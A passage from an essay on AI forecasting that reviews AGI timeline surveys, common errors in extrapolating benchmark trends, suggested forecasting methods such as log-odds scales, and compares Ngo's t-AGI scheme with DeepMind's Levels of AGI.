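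The panel in the spring survey gave much later dates for a milestone that is in some ways easier. The milestone was artificial general intelligence, defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

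Both dates assume that the milestone happens before 2100, and the median member of each group gave that an 80% chance. The experts' figures therefore imply an overall chance of about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050. Their 25% date was 2039, which implies an overall chance of about 20% by then. The question was also whether most of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and they might not agree until some time after it did. Even allowing for these points, the forecasts still differ from those of Lifland and colleagues.

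The panel answered before METR's report and had underestimated nearly every AI measure whose outcome is now known, which gives some reason to expect its dates to be too late. But being wrong by two years about a benchmark does not necessarily mean being wrong by twenty about the replacement of every office job, and the 2022 tournament found no relation between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risks. Sentiment has also swung more than progress has. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how o1 and o3 brought forecasts forward in early 2025, scepticism then grew, and many experts changed their minds again in early 2026.

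### The errors that recur

The most common mistake was extending the wrong trend. Cotra, Todd and the panel all had evidence of faster progress but stayed close to an older, slower rate, and Ryan Greenblatt saw no particular reason in 2025 to expect qualitatively faster progress over the next two years. This caution was reasonable, since apparent accelerations often turn out to be noise. But the errors were all underestimates, and a small difference in doubling time makes a large difference after a year.

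New methods caused the largest errors. Chain-of-thought reasoning helped models reach the forecast MATH score three years early, and reinforcement learning on reasoning probably had a similar effect on the Olympiad and mathematical research. These cases partly support Steinhardt's advice, because extrapolating from past scores was not enough. But nobody is known to have predicted the particular methods by philosophical reasoning either. Forecasters can allow for new methods by widening the upper end of their forecasts, since over several years somebody will probably find one that the trend does not reflect.

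Predictions of usefulness from benchmark scores have been both too high and too low. In 2025, SWE-bench scores rose more slowly than forecasters expected, while revenue rose much faster. This is some evidence against the view that diffusion will be slow, although buying a service is only the first step in reorganising work around it. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, and *AI 2027* overestimated China's response. Yudkowsky had predicted this kind of error. When Christiano's essay suggested that people would already be alarmed before extremely powerful AI arrived, Yudkowsky replied that governments had not reacted to Covid with anything like the urgency described in such stories.

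Most measured trends have been steep but fairly regular, which favours Christiano's view. This does not refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose thresholds concern AI that can act without human help, because progress could look just like this before such a threshold. To test these views before then, the two sides would need to agree on an outcome that they predict differently, which they found very hard in 2021.

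### Better ways to forecast

One remedy is to forecast several measures at once. In August the AI Futures Project used three methods to estimate when AI would fully automate programming, based on time horizons, revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo was struck that his three estimates nearly agreed, though the group conceded that its members might unconsciously have chosen inputs that fitted their existing views. Disagreement between measures is useful too. Someone who tracked both revenue and benchmark scores in 2025 would have noticed that AI was becoming useful faster than the scores suggested.

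Forecasters also need a scale on which equal steps mean roughly equal progress. Todd had underrated the jump from 2% to 4% on a benchmark, which he now considers about as large as one from 10% to 20%. On an S-curve like the one behind the capabilities index, the natural unit is the log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)). FrontierMath scores rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025, a gain of 3.5 in log-odds, from −3.9 to −0.4. Nine more months at that rate would bring the score to about 91%, while extending the percentages in a straight line gives 70%. The actual score was 94%. The example shows how much the scale can matter, though two points chosen with hindsight do not prove the method. When a test is scored only as pass or fail, partial credit or the probability of the right answer can reveal progress earlier.

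Forecasters should also write down in advance what would count as a break. Christiano did this for the Olympiad, and also said which results would not change his mind. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known set of 2024 essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, similarly states what would reverse each verdict and leaves some predictions open. Such grades can go out of date quickly. In the spring the scorecard put AI revenue well below a yearly rate of about $100 billion, but by July OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that figure.

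Forecasters can predict a score correctly without knowing which tasks it would make possible. Cotra considered this question for long time horizons. Several people can often finish a month's work faster by dividing it, but they can't usefully divide a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on everything before it. If most long projects are collections of shorter ones, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might run projects of any size, with some agents planning and others carrying out the pieces. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, because splitting up a six-month project well enough might itself take two months. Even so, a steady rise from 40 hours to 80 could matter more than doubling a shorter time horizon did.

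### Comparing milestones

Forecasters often mean different things by "AGI", and some schemes replace the term with a series of steps. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a scheme based on time. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat them at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-sized projects. Another version compares the system with a group of n experts.

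Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and others, 2023) uses skill instead of time and separates it from breadth.

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile |
| 4, Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone |

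Each level has a narrow and a general version. The paper placed AlphaGo at narrow level 4 and the ChatGPT of 2023 at general level 1. The panel's definition of AGI is close to general level 3, with a limit on cost.

A model can advance on one scheme without advancing on the other. If it goes from average to excellent at one-hour tasks, it rises two levels in DeepMind's scheme but may still be a one-hour AGI on Ngo's. An agent that progresses from hour-long to week-long tasks at the same level of skill would move a long way on Ngo's scale, but might not move on DeepMind's. Both schemes require success on most cognitive tasks, so a METR time horizon of about a working week does not make GPT-6 Astra a one-week AGI. METR measured that horizon mainly on software tasks, at a 50% success rate, and models were still worse than people at judging philosophical arguments.
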